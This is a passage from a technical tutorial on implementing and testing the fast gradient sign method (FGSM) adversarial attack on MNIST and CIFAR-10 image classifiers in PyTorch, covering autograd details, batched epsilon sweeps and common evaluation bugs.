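    optimiser = torch.optim.Adam(model.parameters(), lr=1e-3)
    model.train()
    for _ in range(epochs):
        for x, y in loader:
            x, y = x.to(device), y.to(device)
            optimiser.zero_grad()                  # clear old weight gradients
            F.cross_entropy(model(x), y).backward()
            optimiser.step()                       # lower the loss
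    model.eval()                 # switch layers such as batch norm to test mode
    model.requires_grad_(False)  # the attack needs no weight gradients
```

This is standard training on unmodified images with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Random crops and flips of the CIFAR-10 training images would probably improve clean accuracy but would add code unrelated to the attack. The MNIST network trains quickly on an ordinary processor, but the ResNet really needs a GPU.

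The last two lines prepare the model for the attack. Calling `eval()` changes how certain layers behave, and the next section covers what happens without it. `eval()` doesn't switch off gradients, as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains, so the attack can still differentiate the model. Calling `requires_grad_(False)` stops PyTorch from computing gradients for the weights, but PyTorch still uses their values.

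### The attack, line by line

```python
def gradient_sign(model, x, y):
    """Return the clean logits and the sign of the input gradient."""
    x = x.detach().clone()                              # separate copy
    x.requires_grad_(True)                              # track the pixels
    logits = model(x)                                   # forward pass
    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y, reduction="sum")  # a single number
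    (gradient,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)          # backward pass
    return logits.detach(), gradient.sign()

def step(x, sign, epsilon):
    """Move every pixel by epsilon, then clip to the valid range."""
    moved = x + epsilon * sign
    return moved.clamp(0, 1).detach()

def fgsm(model, x, y, epsilon):
    _, sign = gradient_sign(model, x, y)
    return step(x, sign, epsilon)
```

`detach()` returns a new tensor with no link to any earlier computation. Removing that link matters only when `x` has one, for example when it comes from a previous attack step rather than straight from the data loader. The new tensor also keeps `requires_grad_(True)` in the next line from changing the caller's batch, which would make later passes through the model track unneeded gradients. `clone()` copies the data into its own memory, as a precaution in case someone later rewrites the function with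 operations that overwrite their input.

Setting `requires_grad` lets PyTorch differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. The forward pass produces 250 rows of ten logits. `F.cross_entropy` takes raw logits and applies the softmax itself, so neither network ends in a softmax layer. With `reduction="sum"`, it adds up the losses of all the images in the batch.

`torch.autograd.grad` runs backpropagation from the loss to the pixels. It returns a tuple with one gradient for each input in the call, which is why `gradient` is in brackets with a comma after it. The gradient has the same shape as the batch, so for 250 CIFAR-10 images it has 768,000 entries. The attack uses only their signs, which `sign()` extracts.

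The other function, `step`, implements the formula from the first section. The addition creates a new tensor, leaving `x` unchanged, and `clamp(0, 1)` does the clipping. The final `detach()` usually has no effect, because neither `x` nor the sign tensor has a computation history. If the caller's `x` already requires gradients, however, `detach()` prevents the perturbed batch from staying connected to `x` in the computation graph.

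### What autograd records

Autograd is the part of PyTorch that computes gradients. During the forward pass, it builds a graph of the operations that produce the loss and saves the intermediate values the backward pass will need. Backpropagation then follows this graph back from the loss. According to PyTorch, autograd records an operation only if at least one input requires a gradient. With frozen weights, it would therefore record nothing unless the pixels require gradients, in which case it records every operation between them and the loss.

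A fully connected layer shows why the attack can do without weight gradients. Suppose the layer computes $h = Wa + b$ from an input $a$, and the backward pass has already reached $h$ with the gradient $u = \partial J / \partial h$. Two gradients are then available:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = W^\top u, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial W} = u\,a^\top$$

The gradient with respect to $a$ passes back through the earlier layers to the pixels. It depends on the value of $W$ but not on $\partial J / \partial W$, which only an optimiser would need. Freezing the weights removes the second product, which computes $\partial J / \partial W$, from every layer.

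Autograd also has to assign a gradient at points where none exists. Both networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a corner at zero. At a corner in a convex function, PyTorch uses the possible slope that is smallest in magnitude, which for ReLU is 0. If a pixel affects the loss only through ReLU units whose inputs are zero or negative, its gradient is exactly zero and FGSM doesn't change it.

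The attack can't run inside a block that turns gradients off. Many evaluation functions have a `torch.no_grad()` decorator, which makes PyTorch ignore `requires_grad`. Calling `gradient_sign` from such a function causes an error because PyTorch hasn't recorded a graph to backpropagate through. It is better to compute the gradient with recording on and turn it off only for the forward pass that checks the perturbed images.

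### Why not call backward()?

Training code normally calls `loss.backward()`, and many FGSM implementations do the same before reading the gradient from the batch:

```python
loss.backward()
sign = x.grad.sign()
```

On a fresh copy of the batch, calling `backward()` on the loss gives the same signs as `torch.autograd.grad`, but it also adds gradients to the `.grad` attribute of all the leaf tensors used to compute the loss, as PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.backward* describes. A leaf is a tensor that no recorded operation produced, such as a weight or the batch itself. If the weights aren't frozen, the attack on the ResNet therefore also stores 11.2 million weight gradients, about 45 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. `torch.autograd.grad` returns only the requested gradients and doesn't accumulate them in `.grad`, as PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* specifies.

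The extra weight gradients only waste computation when the weights stay fixed, but they can corrupt the result in adversarial training, where each update uses freshly perturbed images. If the loop clears the weight gradients, runs the attack with `backward()`, and then calls `backward()` again on the loss for the perturbed images, the optimiser uses the sum of both gradients. The model then unintentionally trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Clearing the gradients again after the attack fixes this, and using `torch.autograd.grad` for the attack avoids it.

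The same accumulation can make the input gradient wrong if an attack reuses a batch. Say a pixel's gradient is +0.3 on the first call and −0.2 on the second. Its `.grad` is then +0.1, so the second step moves the pixel the wrong way.

Another common bug depends on the hardware. The following code marks the batch first and moves it to the GPU afterwards:

```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
x = x.to(device)
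```

Moving `x` to a GPU is a recorded operation, so the new `x` isn't a leaf and `backward()` doesn't fill its `.grad`. The attribute keeps its default value of `None`, according to PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016). On a machine without a GPU, the move returns the original tensor, so the code works. `torch.autograd.grad` works in both cases because it can return the gradient for a non-leaf tensor.

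`torch.autograd.grad` is also stricter. By default, it raises an error if the loss doesn't depend on the tensor in the call, which can happen if the code passes a different copy of the batch to the model. Alternatively, `loss.backward(inputs=[x])` accumulates a gradient for `x` alone.

### Summing or averaging the loss

The attack needs a separate gradient for each image, yet it differentiates only one number for the whole batch. This works because each image affects only its own loss. If $J_j$ is the loss of image $j$ in a batch of $N$, then

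$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x^{(i)}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j = \frac{\partial J_i}{\partial x^{(i)}},$$

since every other term is constant with respect to image $i$. The condition holds for both networks in evaluation mode.

PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy* uses the `"mean"` reduction by default, which divides the summed loss by the batch size $N$. In a batch of 250, this makes every gradient entry 250 times smaller but doesn't change its sign, so the attack is the same with either reduction. The sum is slightly safer in low-precision arithmetic. A gradient entry of 0.000005 divided by 250 rounds to zero as a 16-bit floating-point number, which would leave the pixel unchanged. This is rarely a concern with the 32-bit numbers that the script uses.

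PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* also offers class weights and label smoothing. A positive class weight multiplies an image's whole loss, so it doesn't change the signs of the gradient. Label smoothing replaces the correct label with a mixture of all the labels, which can change the gradient's direction. An attack meant to make the correct label less probable should therefore use the loss without smoothing, even if the model was trained with it.

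The sign has another convenient property here. Some code computes the gradient with respect to the normalised input, $u = (x - m)/s$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial u},$$

and because $s$ is positive, both gradients have the same signs. The step itself still has to use pixel units. For the Euclidean step, even the direction could change, because the three colour channels of CIFAR-10 have different standard deviations.

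### One backward pass for every epsilon

FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image. It uses epsilon only afterwards, to scale the signs of that gradient.

As epsilon grows, the image moves along a straight line until some of its pixels reach the end of their range. The gradient determines the whole path, so a test over many values of epsilon needs only one backward pass per batch. This sweep completes the script:

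```python
def sweep(model, loader, epsilons):
    total = clean = 0
    still_right = [0] * len(epsilons)
    for x, y in loader:
        x, y = x.to(device), y.to(device)
        logits, sign = gradient_sign(model, x, y)  # the only backward pass
        right = logits.argmax(dim=1) == y          # correct before the attack
        total += len(y)
        clean += right.sum().item()
        for i, epsilon in enumerate(epsilons):
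            with torch.no_grad():                  # forward pass only
                after = model(step(x, sign, epsilon)).argmax(dim=1)
            still_right[i] += (right & (after == y)).sum().item()
    print(f"clean accuracy {clean / total:.4f}")
    for epsilon, n in zip(epsilons, still_right):
        print(f"epsilon {epsilon:.4f}  accuracy {n / total:.4f}  "
              f"success rate {1 - n / clean:.4f}")

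SETTINGS = {  # network, mean, standard deviation, epochs, epsilons
    "mnist": (mnist_network, [0.1307], [0.3081], 5,
              [0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30]),
    "cifar10": (cifar_network, [0.4914, 0.4822, 0.4465],
                [0.2470, 0.2435, 0.2616], 15,
                [k / 255 for k in (1, 2, 4, 8, 16)]),
}

if __name__ == "__main__":
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    for name, (network, mean, std, epochs, epsilons) in SETTINGS.items():
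        train_loader, test_loader = make_loaders(name)
        model = Normalised(network(), mean, std).to(device)
        train(model, train_loader, epochs)
        print(name)
        sweep(model, test_loader, epsilons)
```

Computing the gradient also produces the clean logits, so the script measures clean accuracy without another forward pass. It counts an image as surviving only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. FGSM occasionally corrects a misclassification by accident, and the `right &` in the inner loop keeps those images out of the accuracy under attack. The last column is the attack success rate.

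For $K$ non-zero values of epsilon, each batch needs $K + 1$ forward passes and one backward pass. The `no_grad` block keeps PyTorch from recording the checking passes when a model has trainable weights. The weights here are frozen, so PyTorch wouldn't record those passes anyway. Inference mode, which PyTorch recommends for evaluation code, would also work here and can be faster, but autograd can't later use tensors created in it.

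A multi-step attack such as PGD, which repeats small sign steps and projects the image back into the allowed region, can't reuse one gradient across budgets because each gradient depends on where the previous steps ended. Ten steps at each of six budgets require 60 backward passes per batch, compared with one for the FGSM sweep.

The shared gradient also makes it cheap to estimate each image's breaking epsilon, the smallest budget at which FGSM makes the model misclassify it. This optional function tries a grid of values from largest to smallest, so the smallest successful value overwrites the others:

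```python
def breaking_epsilon(model, x, y, grid):
    _, sign = gradient_sign(model, x, y)
    result = torch.full((len(y),), float("inf"), device=x.device)
    for epsilon in sorted(grid, reverse=True):
        with torch.no_grad():
            wrong = model(step(x, sign, epsilon)).argmax(dim=1) != y
        result[wrong] = epsilon
    return result
```

If the grid includes 0, images that the model misclassifies without an attack get a value of 0. Images that it classifies correctly at every epsilon in the grid keep the value infinity. The estimate can be too high by the grid spacing or more. For example, an image that is classified correctly at 0.05 and misclassified at 0.10 gets 0.10, even if 0.06 would have been enough. Repeatedly halving the interval would take fewer forward passes, but it assumes that an image stays misclassified at every larger epsilon. This isn't always true of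 real networks, since the path can leave the region of a wrong label and re-enter the region of the correct one.

### Choosing a wrong label

The targeted step from the previous section needs only two changed lines in `fgsm`, one for the label and one for the minus sign:

```python
def fgsm_targeted(model, x, target, epsilon):
    _, sign = gradient_sign(model, x, target)  # the wrong label, not y
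    return step(x, sign, -epsilon)             # minus, to lower this loss
```

A simple way to choose targets at random is to add a number from 1 to 9 to each correct label and take the remainder after division by 10:

```python
shift = torch.randint(1, 10, y.shape, device=y.device)
target = (y + shift) % 10
```

This picks one of the wrong labels, each with equal probability. The targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts `target`, so `sweep` would need to count any other wrong label as a failure.

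The previous section showed that trying every wrong label can reach a higher loss than the untargeted step. All nine attempts start from the same clean image, so they can share a forward pass:

```python
def fgsm_all_targets(model, x, y, epsilon, classes=10):
    """Try each wrong label; keep the image with the highest loss on y."""
    z = x.detach().clone().requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model(z)
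    best = x.detach().clone()
    best_loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y, reduction="none").detach().clone()
    for k in range(1, classes):
        loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, (y + k) % classes, reduction="sum")
        (gradient,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss, z, retain_graph=True)
        candidate = step(x, gradient.sign(), -epsilon)
        with torch.no_grad():
            new_loss = F.cross_entropy(model(candidate), y, reduction="none")
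        better = new_loss > best_loss
        best[better] = candidate[better]
        best_loss[better] = new_loss[better]
    return best
```

PyTorch normally frees the graph after a backward pass, so the backward pass for the second target would raise an error. Setting `retain_graph=True` keeps the graph in memory. The PyTorch documentation describes this option as rarely necessary, but here nine different losses depend on the same forward pass. At a single epsilon, the function needs nine backward passes and ten forward passes, while `fgsm` needs one of each. The candidate with the highest loss isn't always misclassified, as the first section explained, so to count errors it is better to check whether any of the nine candidates changes the prediction.

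### How the official tutorial differs

Inkawhich implements the same attack with a different design, and much of the FGSM code that people write follows it:

| | Inkawhich's tutorial | Script above |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | `log_softmax` in the network, then `nll_loss` | `cross_entropy` on logits |
| Images per pass | 1 | 250 |
| Gradient | `backward()`, once for each epsilon | `torch.autograd.grad`, once in total |
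| Normalisation | In the data loader | Inside the model |
| Images wrong before the attack | Skipped | Excluded from the count |
| Check of the perturbed image | Records a second graph | Records nothing |

According to the PyTorch documentation, cross-entropy with class labels is equivalent to a log-softmax followed by `nll_loss`, the negative log-likelihood. Passing the tutorial network's output to `cross_entropy` applies the log-softmax twice, but the loss is the same. The outputs are already logarithms of probabilities that sum to one, so a second log-softmax doesn't change them. A second softmax would change ordinary probabilities, however.

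The tutorial normalises images in the data loader, so its attack code has to convert between normalised and pixel values. It computes the gradient with respect to the normalised image. This gradient has the same signs as the gradient with respect to the pixels. The code then restores the image to the pixel scale, takes the step, clips to the range from 0 to 1, and normalises the result before the second forward pass. This is correct, but each new attack has to repeat the conversions in the right order.

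The tutorial repeats the full attack for each of seven values of epsilon, including zero. On a test set where the network starts with almost every digit right, this takes about 69,000 backward passes on single images. The script above takes 40, one for each batch of 250. Part of the saving comes from batching and part from reusing the gradient across epsilons. If the forward pass of one image counts as one unit of work, computing the gradients for the weights takes roughly one more unit, and so does computing the gradients for each layer's input. Over seven epsilons, the tutorial uses about 28 units per image: 14 forward passes and seven backward passes at two units each. The script uses about eight, with seven forward passes and one backward pass without weight gradients. Batching also lets a GPU process many images at once. The tutorial page took about two and a half minutes to run on a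 GPU, including downloads and plots.

Inkawhich suggests batching as an extension, but changing `batch_size` isn't enough. The code calls `.item()` on the predictions, which works only for a tensor with one element. It also divides the number of correctly classified digits by `len(test_loader)`, the number of batches, which equals the number of images only when each batch contains one.

The tutorial also calls `model.zero_grad()` before every backward pass. This clears the weight gradients, which the attack doesn't use, but not the image's gradient. The image's gradient is still correct because each image is a new tensor with an empty `.grad`. A multi-step attack that reuses one tensor would also need to clear `data.grad` before each backward pass.

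Anyone who already has the tutorial's network class, `Net`, and its downloaded weights can skip the training and use them with the faster sweep. These lines replace the last part of the script:

```python
network = Net()
network.load_state_dict(torch.load("data/lenet_mnist_model.pth",
                                   map_location=device, weights_only=True))
model = Normalised(network, [0.1307], [0.3081]).to(device)
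model.eval()
model.requires_grad_(False)
_, test_loader = make_loaders("mnist")
sweep(model, test_loader, [0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30])
```

With the same weights, both programs should give the same accuracies, except in rare cases where floating-point rounding changes a digit's predicted label.

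## How can you check that the attack is implemented correctly?

A faulty FGSM implementation usually runs without errors and prints a plausible accuracy. Most bugs weaken the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The paper on DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at an epsilon of 0.3. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) re-implemented the attack and reached 66% on the same model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) still lists unverified implementations among the main reasons why robustness tests are unreliable.

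The tests below use one batch of test images, the `fgsm` function from the previous section, and a copy of the trained model converted to 64-bit precision to keep rounding errors negligible.

```python
import copy

model64 = copy.deepcopy(model).double()
x, y = next(iter(test_loader))
x, y = x.to(device).double(), y.to(device)
epsilon = 0.1
x_adv = fgsm(model64, x, y, epsilon)
```

### Budget, pixel range and epsilon zero

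```python
# Budget: the largest change equals epsilon
change = (x_adv - x).abs().max().item()
assert abs(change - epsilon) < 1e-6

# Range: every value is still a valid pixel
assert x_adv.min() >= 0 and x_adv.max() <= 1

# Epsilon 0: the model's output stays the same
same = fgsm(model64, x, y, 0.0)
assert torch.allclose(model64(same), model64(x))
```

The budget test checks that no pixel value changes by more than epsilon. It also checks that the largest change equals epsilon, because an attack that returned the clean images would otherwise pass. Code that multiplies epsilon by the gradient instead of its sign fails this test, since its largest change almost never equals epsilon.

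The range test catches a missing clip. Without clipping, a black pixel with a negative gradient moves to −0.1, which no image file can store. Allowing the attack to use such values can make the model look less robust than it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) includes both the budget and the pixel range as constraints in its definition of the attack.

At epsilon 0 the attack should change nothing. Adding 0.0 to the list of epsilons in `sweep` extends this test to all 10,000 images, and the accuracy at that epsilon should equal the clean accuracy. Inkawhich keeps 0 in the tutorial's list for the same purpose and gets 9,912 digits right, which you can try to match by loading the tutorial's weights. The test catches faulty preprocessing and active dropout, but not a wrong direction, because the code multiplies the direction by zero.

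### Does the loss rise as predicted?

For a very small epsilon, the linearised loss is almost exact, so the loss should rise by $g \cdot (x_{\text{adv}} - x)$. Without clipping, this equals $\epsilon \|g\|_1$. The next function divides the measured rise by that prediction:

```python
def loss_ratio(model, x, y, small=1e-6):
    # Keep away from 0 and 1, and break ties between equal pixels.
    x = 0.05 + 0.9 * x + 0.01 * torch.rand_like(x)
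    x.requires_grad_(True)
    before = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="sum")
    (g,) = torch.autograd.grad(before, x)
    moved = fgsm(model, x, y, small)
    with torch.no_grad():
        after = F.cross_entropy(model(moved), y, reduction="sum")
    return ((after - before) / (small * g.abs().sum())).item()

assert abs(loss_ratio(model64, x, y) - 1) < 0.01
```

For the logistic regression from the derivation, the ratio is 1.62 at an epsilon of 0.4, because the loss curves upwards. It falls to 1.013 at 0.01 and 1.001 at 0.001.

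If the test fails, the ratio helps locate the bug. A ratio of −1 means the attack has an extra minus sign. A ratio near 0 means the step is unrelated to the gradient, for example because the signs come from a different batch. Other ratios follow the $(2q - 1)$ rule, so a ratio of 0.5 means the signs are right for pixels holding three quarters of the gradient's total magnitude.

The first line of the function adds a little random noise to break ties in networks with max pooling, such as the tutorial's. A max pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, and on a uniform black background several values tie exactly. The loss may not be differentiable there, so without the noise even a correct attack may give a ratio different from 1.

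A model can pass this test and still have a useless gradient. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a defence that processes each image before classifying it. One version rounded the pixels with a function that jumps upwards at intervals but slopes slightly downwards between the jumps. Autograd computes this slope correctly, and a tiny step would confirm it, but following it leads away from the adversarial examples. It therefore helps to check that the loss also rises at the epsilon used in the experiment. In Sabre's published results for spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under FGSM, which should have prompted a search for a bug.

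### A gradient derived by hand

The ratio test relies on autograd and on the loss function in the code. Softmax regression, a classifier with a single linear layer, allows an independent check. Its logits are $z = Wx + b$, and its loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to the logits gives $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $y$ now stands for a vector with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule,

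$$\nabla_x J = W^\top (p - y).$$

Take two pixels, three labels with the weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and biases that make the logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the first label is correct, $p - y$ is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) and the input gradient is (−0.425, 0.335). FGSM should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. The code makes the same comparison for 784 pixels:

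```python
layer = nn.Linear(784, 10).double()
xs = torch.rand(5, 784, dtype=torch.float64)
ys = torch.randint(0, 10, (5,))
_, sign = gradient_sign(layer, xs, ys)
p = layer(xs).softmax(dim=1)
by_hand = (p - F.one_hot(ys, 10)) @ layer.weight
assert torch.equal(sign, by_hand.sign())
```

The layer needs no training, so you can run this test before you have a model. It catches a wrong loss function, a wrong label or an extra softmax in the attack code.

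### Random signs and the shape of the curve

Random noise with the same epsilon should do much less damage than FGSM, because its contributions mostly cancel. One extra line in `sweep`, directly after the call to `gradient_sign`, runs the comparison:

```python
sign = 2 * torch.randint_like(sign, 2) - 1  # each entry is -1 or +1
```

If randomly adding or subtracting epsilon at each pixel lowers accuracy about as much as FGSM does, the attack's direction is probably wrong, or epsilon is so large that any change of that size ruins the images. An epsilon near 0.1 is suitable for MNIST. At larger values, clipping biases the noise toward brighter pixels. Black pixels can't get darker, so the background brightens by half of epsilon on average.

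*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends two checks on the curve of accuracy against epsilon. A larger epsilon should never lower the attack's success rate. At an epsilon of 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because an attacker can turn every image solid grey. DEEPSEC failed the first check, reporting a lower success rate on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.6 than at 0.2.

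Both rules describe an attacker who makes the best use of the budget. FGSM doesn't always do so, because its straight path can re-enter the correct label's region. A small rise in accuracy is therefore a reason to run the other tests, but not proof that the code is wrong.

### Normalised units

The tutorial's MNIST network takes normalised pixels, $u = (x - 0.1307)/0.3081$. If the code adds 0.3 to $u$, the pixel moves by only $0.3 \times 0.3081 = 0.092$. A change of 0.3 on the pixel scale is $0.3/0.3081 = 0.974$ in normalised units. Inkawhich reports an accuracy of 14% at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 87% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, so this mistake would raise the measured accuracy from 14% to nearly 90%. The budget test catches it if the code converts both images back to the pixel scale before comparing them.

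Clipping in the wrong units causes a different error. After normalisation, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. Clamping to the range from 0 to 1 raises black to 0, a dark grey of 0.13 on the pixel scale, and lowers white to 1, a mid-grey of 0.44. The image loses more than two thirds of its contrast, even at epsilon 0. Code with both mistakes takes too small a step but also damages the image, so its accuracy may look reasonable by accident.

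The `Normalised` wrapper avoids the problem. Code that has to work on normalised images can use the conversion in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026), which divides epsilon by each channel's standard deviation and clips the perturbed image to the range between the normalised values of black and white.

```python
def fgsm_normalised(network, u, y, epsilon, mean, std):
    """u is normalised; epsilon is on the pixel scale."""
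    _, sign = gradient_sign(network, u, y)
    moved = u + (epsilon / std) * sign
    return moved.clamp((0 - mean) / std, (1 - mean) / std)
```

Here `mean` and `std` are tensors with one entry per channel, in the shape that the wrapper stores. For an epsilon of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the conversion gives these values:

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | 8/255 in normalised units | Black | White |
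|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4914 | 0.2470 | 0.127 | −1.99 | 2.06 |
| Green | 0.4822 | 0.2435 | 0.129 | −1.98 | 2.13 |
| Blue | 0.4465 | 0.2616 | 0.120 | −1.71 | 2.12 |

Adding 8/255 to the normalised image without converting it would change the pixels by only about 2/255, a quarter of the intended budget.

The effective size of a published epsilon also depends on how the images were preprocessed. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 0.1, but their preprocessed images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for ordinary CIFAR-10 pixels. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the images, that epsilon would be about 0.05 on the pixel scale, or 13/255.

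### Dropout and batch normalisation

The tutorial's network has two dropout layers, which switch off a random share of units during training. Without `model.eval()`, the attack computes its gradient on one random version of the network and checks the result on another. The epsilon-zero test then fails because two passes over the same images give different outputs.

Batch normalisation left in training mode is harder to catch. It rescales each channel by the mean and variance of the current batch, so one image's loss depends on the other images, and the gradient of the summed loss no longer separates into one gradient per image. Every forward pass also updates the running averages that the layer uses in evaluation mode, even inside a `no_grad` block and with frozen weights, so running the attack gradually changes the model being tested.

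The epsilon-zero test misses this, since the same batch has the same mean and variance in both passes. Comparing an image's output within the batch to its output alone reveals the problem:

```python
assert not any(m.training for m in model64.modules())
assert torch.allclose(model64(x)[:1], model64(x[:1]))
```

Neither of the script's two networks has dropout, and only the ResNet, which is used for CIFAR-10, has batch normalisation. A missing `eval()` call would therefore distort the CIFAR-10 results but not the MNIST results.

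Another check is to repeat the whole evaluation. FGSM has no random component, so runs on the same model and images should give the same success rate. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Drawing a new random sample of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Active dropout is one possible explanation for the remaining variation.

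### Softmax applied twice

If a network ends in a softmax layer, `F.cross_entropy` applies a second softmax to its probabilities. The code still runs and the predicted labels stay the same, but the loss is wrong. With ten labels, the best possible output is a 1 for the correct label and nine 0s, which gives a loss of $\log(e + 9) - 1 = 1.46$ instead of 0. A classifier with high accuracy whose loss never falls below 1.46 almost certainly has this bug. Another sign is that each row of `model(x)` sums to 1.

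The extra softmax often has little effect on FGSM. When the network is confident and correct, it multiplies the contribution of every wrong label to the gradient by nearly the same factor, about 0.85, so most of the gradient's signs stay the same. The gradient's direction changes more when the network is uncertain about an image. Once the network confidently misclassifies an image, the gradient nearly vanishes, which hinders attacks that take several steps.

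### Gradients that round to zero

A correct implementation can still fail on a very confident model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient for any network as

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. This wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because the sign of a nonzero number doesn't depend on its size. In floating-point arithmetic, the coefficients eventually round to zero, and the sign of zero is zero. FGSM then returns the image unchanged, and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

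The gap between the two largest logits determines when this happens. If only one other label has a significant probability, $1 - p_y$ is about $e^{-\text{gap}}$. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest rounding error at $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit numbers, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit and $2^{-52}$ for 64-bit. By that measure, the gradient becomes unreliable at gaps of about 7, 16 and 36, respectively. In 16-bit, that corresponds to a confidence of 99.9%, which is common for a trained digit classifier.

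The gradient can go wrong before it disappears. At a gap of 20, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the first term of the formula is zero. The rival's probability of 0.000000002 is still representable, so its term remains. The step then raises the wrong logits but makes no attempt to lower the correct one. Comparing the two precisions shows both problems:

```python
_, sign32 = gradient_sign(model, x.float(), y)
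_, sign64 = gradient_sign(model64, x, y)
dead = (sign32 == 0).flatten(1).all(dim=1)
print("images without a gradient:", dead.sum().item())
print("share of equal signs:", (sign32 == sign64).float().mean().item())
```

A few zeros in the gradient are normal, because some pixels affect the loss only through inactive ReLU units. An image whose whole gradient is zero needs attention, and Pintor and colleagues use this as an automatic warning. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a similar check on 500 images, which found no infinite or undefined values and only 10–30% of entries smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

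The usual remedy is to make the model less confident while computing the gradient. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. This doesn't change the predicted labels, but it changes the relative weights of the wrong labels in the gradient, so the signs may differ from those of the exact gradient. On a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every gradient entry was zero, Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective until they rescaled the logits. Yu and colleagues set the divisor for each image based on the gap between its two largest logits.

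Pintor and colleagues found a similar failure in defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the network's last layer. Accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% when they computed the attack from the logits instead of the softmax outputs.

Higher precision doesn't help if the model rounds its input. A later version of Sabre rounded pixels to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was about 90%. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final check, and measured 0% accuracy.

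### Rounding to 8 bits

Saving an adversarial image as a PNG file rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255. If epsilon is also a multiple of 1/255, such as 8/255, rounding doesn't change the perturbed values. An epsilon of 0.1 equals 25.5/255, so a saved pixel can end up 26/255, or about 0.102, from its original value, which exceeds epsilon. If epsilon is below 0.5/255, rounding removes the perturbation entirely. This would happen to the smallest perturbation in Ma's study, 0.25/255, although it is still useful for measuring how sensitive the network is to its input.

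Converting the images to 8-bit integers can also add an error. `(x * 255).to(torch.uint8)` discards the fraction instead of rounding, so 7.9999 becomes 7. Calling `.round()` before the cast prevents this. If the evaluation uses saved images, it should reload the files and repeat the budget test, with an allowance for rounding.

### Which images to count

Two correct programs can report different results for the same attack. In the first section's example, dividing the 36 images still classified correctly after the attack by all 100 images gives an accuracy of 36%, while dividing by the 90 initially correct ones gives 40%. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers also count any change of label as a success, even if the clean image was already misclassified, so an attack can count as successful when it corrects the model's mistake.

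Comparing success rates that have different denominators can be misleading. DEEPSEC tested two attacks that aim for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, one with a single step and one with many. Against one defence, it reported a success rate of 39% for the single-step attack and only 16.3% for the stronger multi-step attack. Carlini found that the first rate was calculated from just the 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, and the second from all 1,000. The single-step attack had therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the multi-step attack on 163.

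Averaging the accuracy of each batch can also shift a result. With batches of 128, the last batch of a 10,000-image test set has only 16 images, so each of them counts eight times as much as an image in a full batch. The `sweep` function avoids this by adding up counts and dividing once at the end. It also prints clean accuracy, which a reader needs to convert between the two denominators.

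## How does misclassification grow with epsilon on MNIST?

On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM falls slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Inkawhich's tutorial prints the following accuracies for its small convolutional network. The last two columns are calculated from the printed counts.

| Epsilon | Accuracy under attack | Points lost since the previous row | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
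| 0 | 99.12% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 96.05% | 3.1 | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 87.43% | 8.6 | 11.8% |
| 0.15 | 71.08% | 16.4 | 28.3% |
| 0.20 | 48.59% | 22.5 | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 27.18% | 21.4 | 72.6% |
| 0.30 | 14.11% | 13.1 | 85.8% |

The tutorial's commentary doesn't match this output. It gives the accuracy drop between epsilon 0.15 and 0.2 as 25%, but the output shows a drop of 22.5 percentage points, or 32% in relative terms. It also describes accuracy as reaching the level of random guessing between 0.25 and 0.3, but 14.11% is still above the 10% expected from guessing. The page was published in 2018 and last updated in January 2025, so the commentary may describe an earlier run with different weights. The printed output is the safer source because it includes the raw counts.

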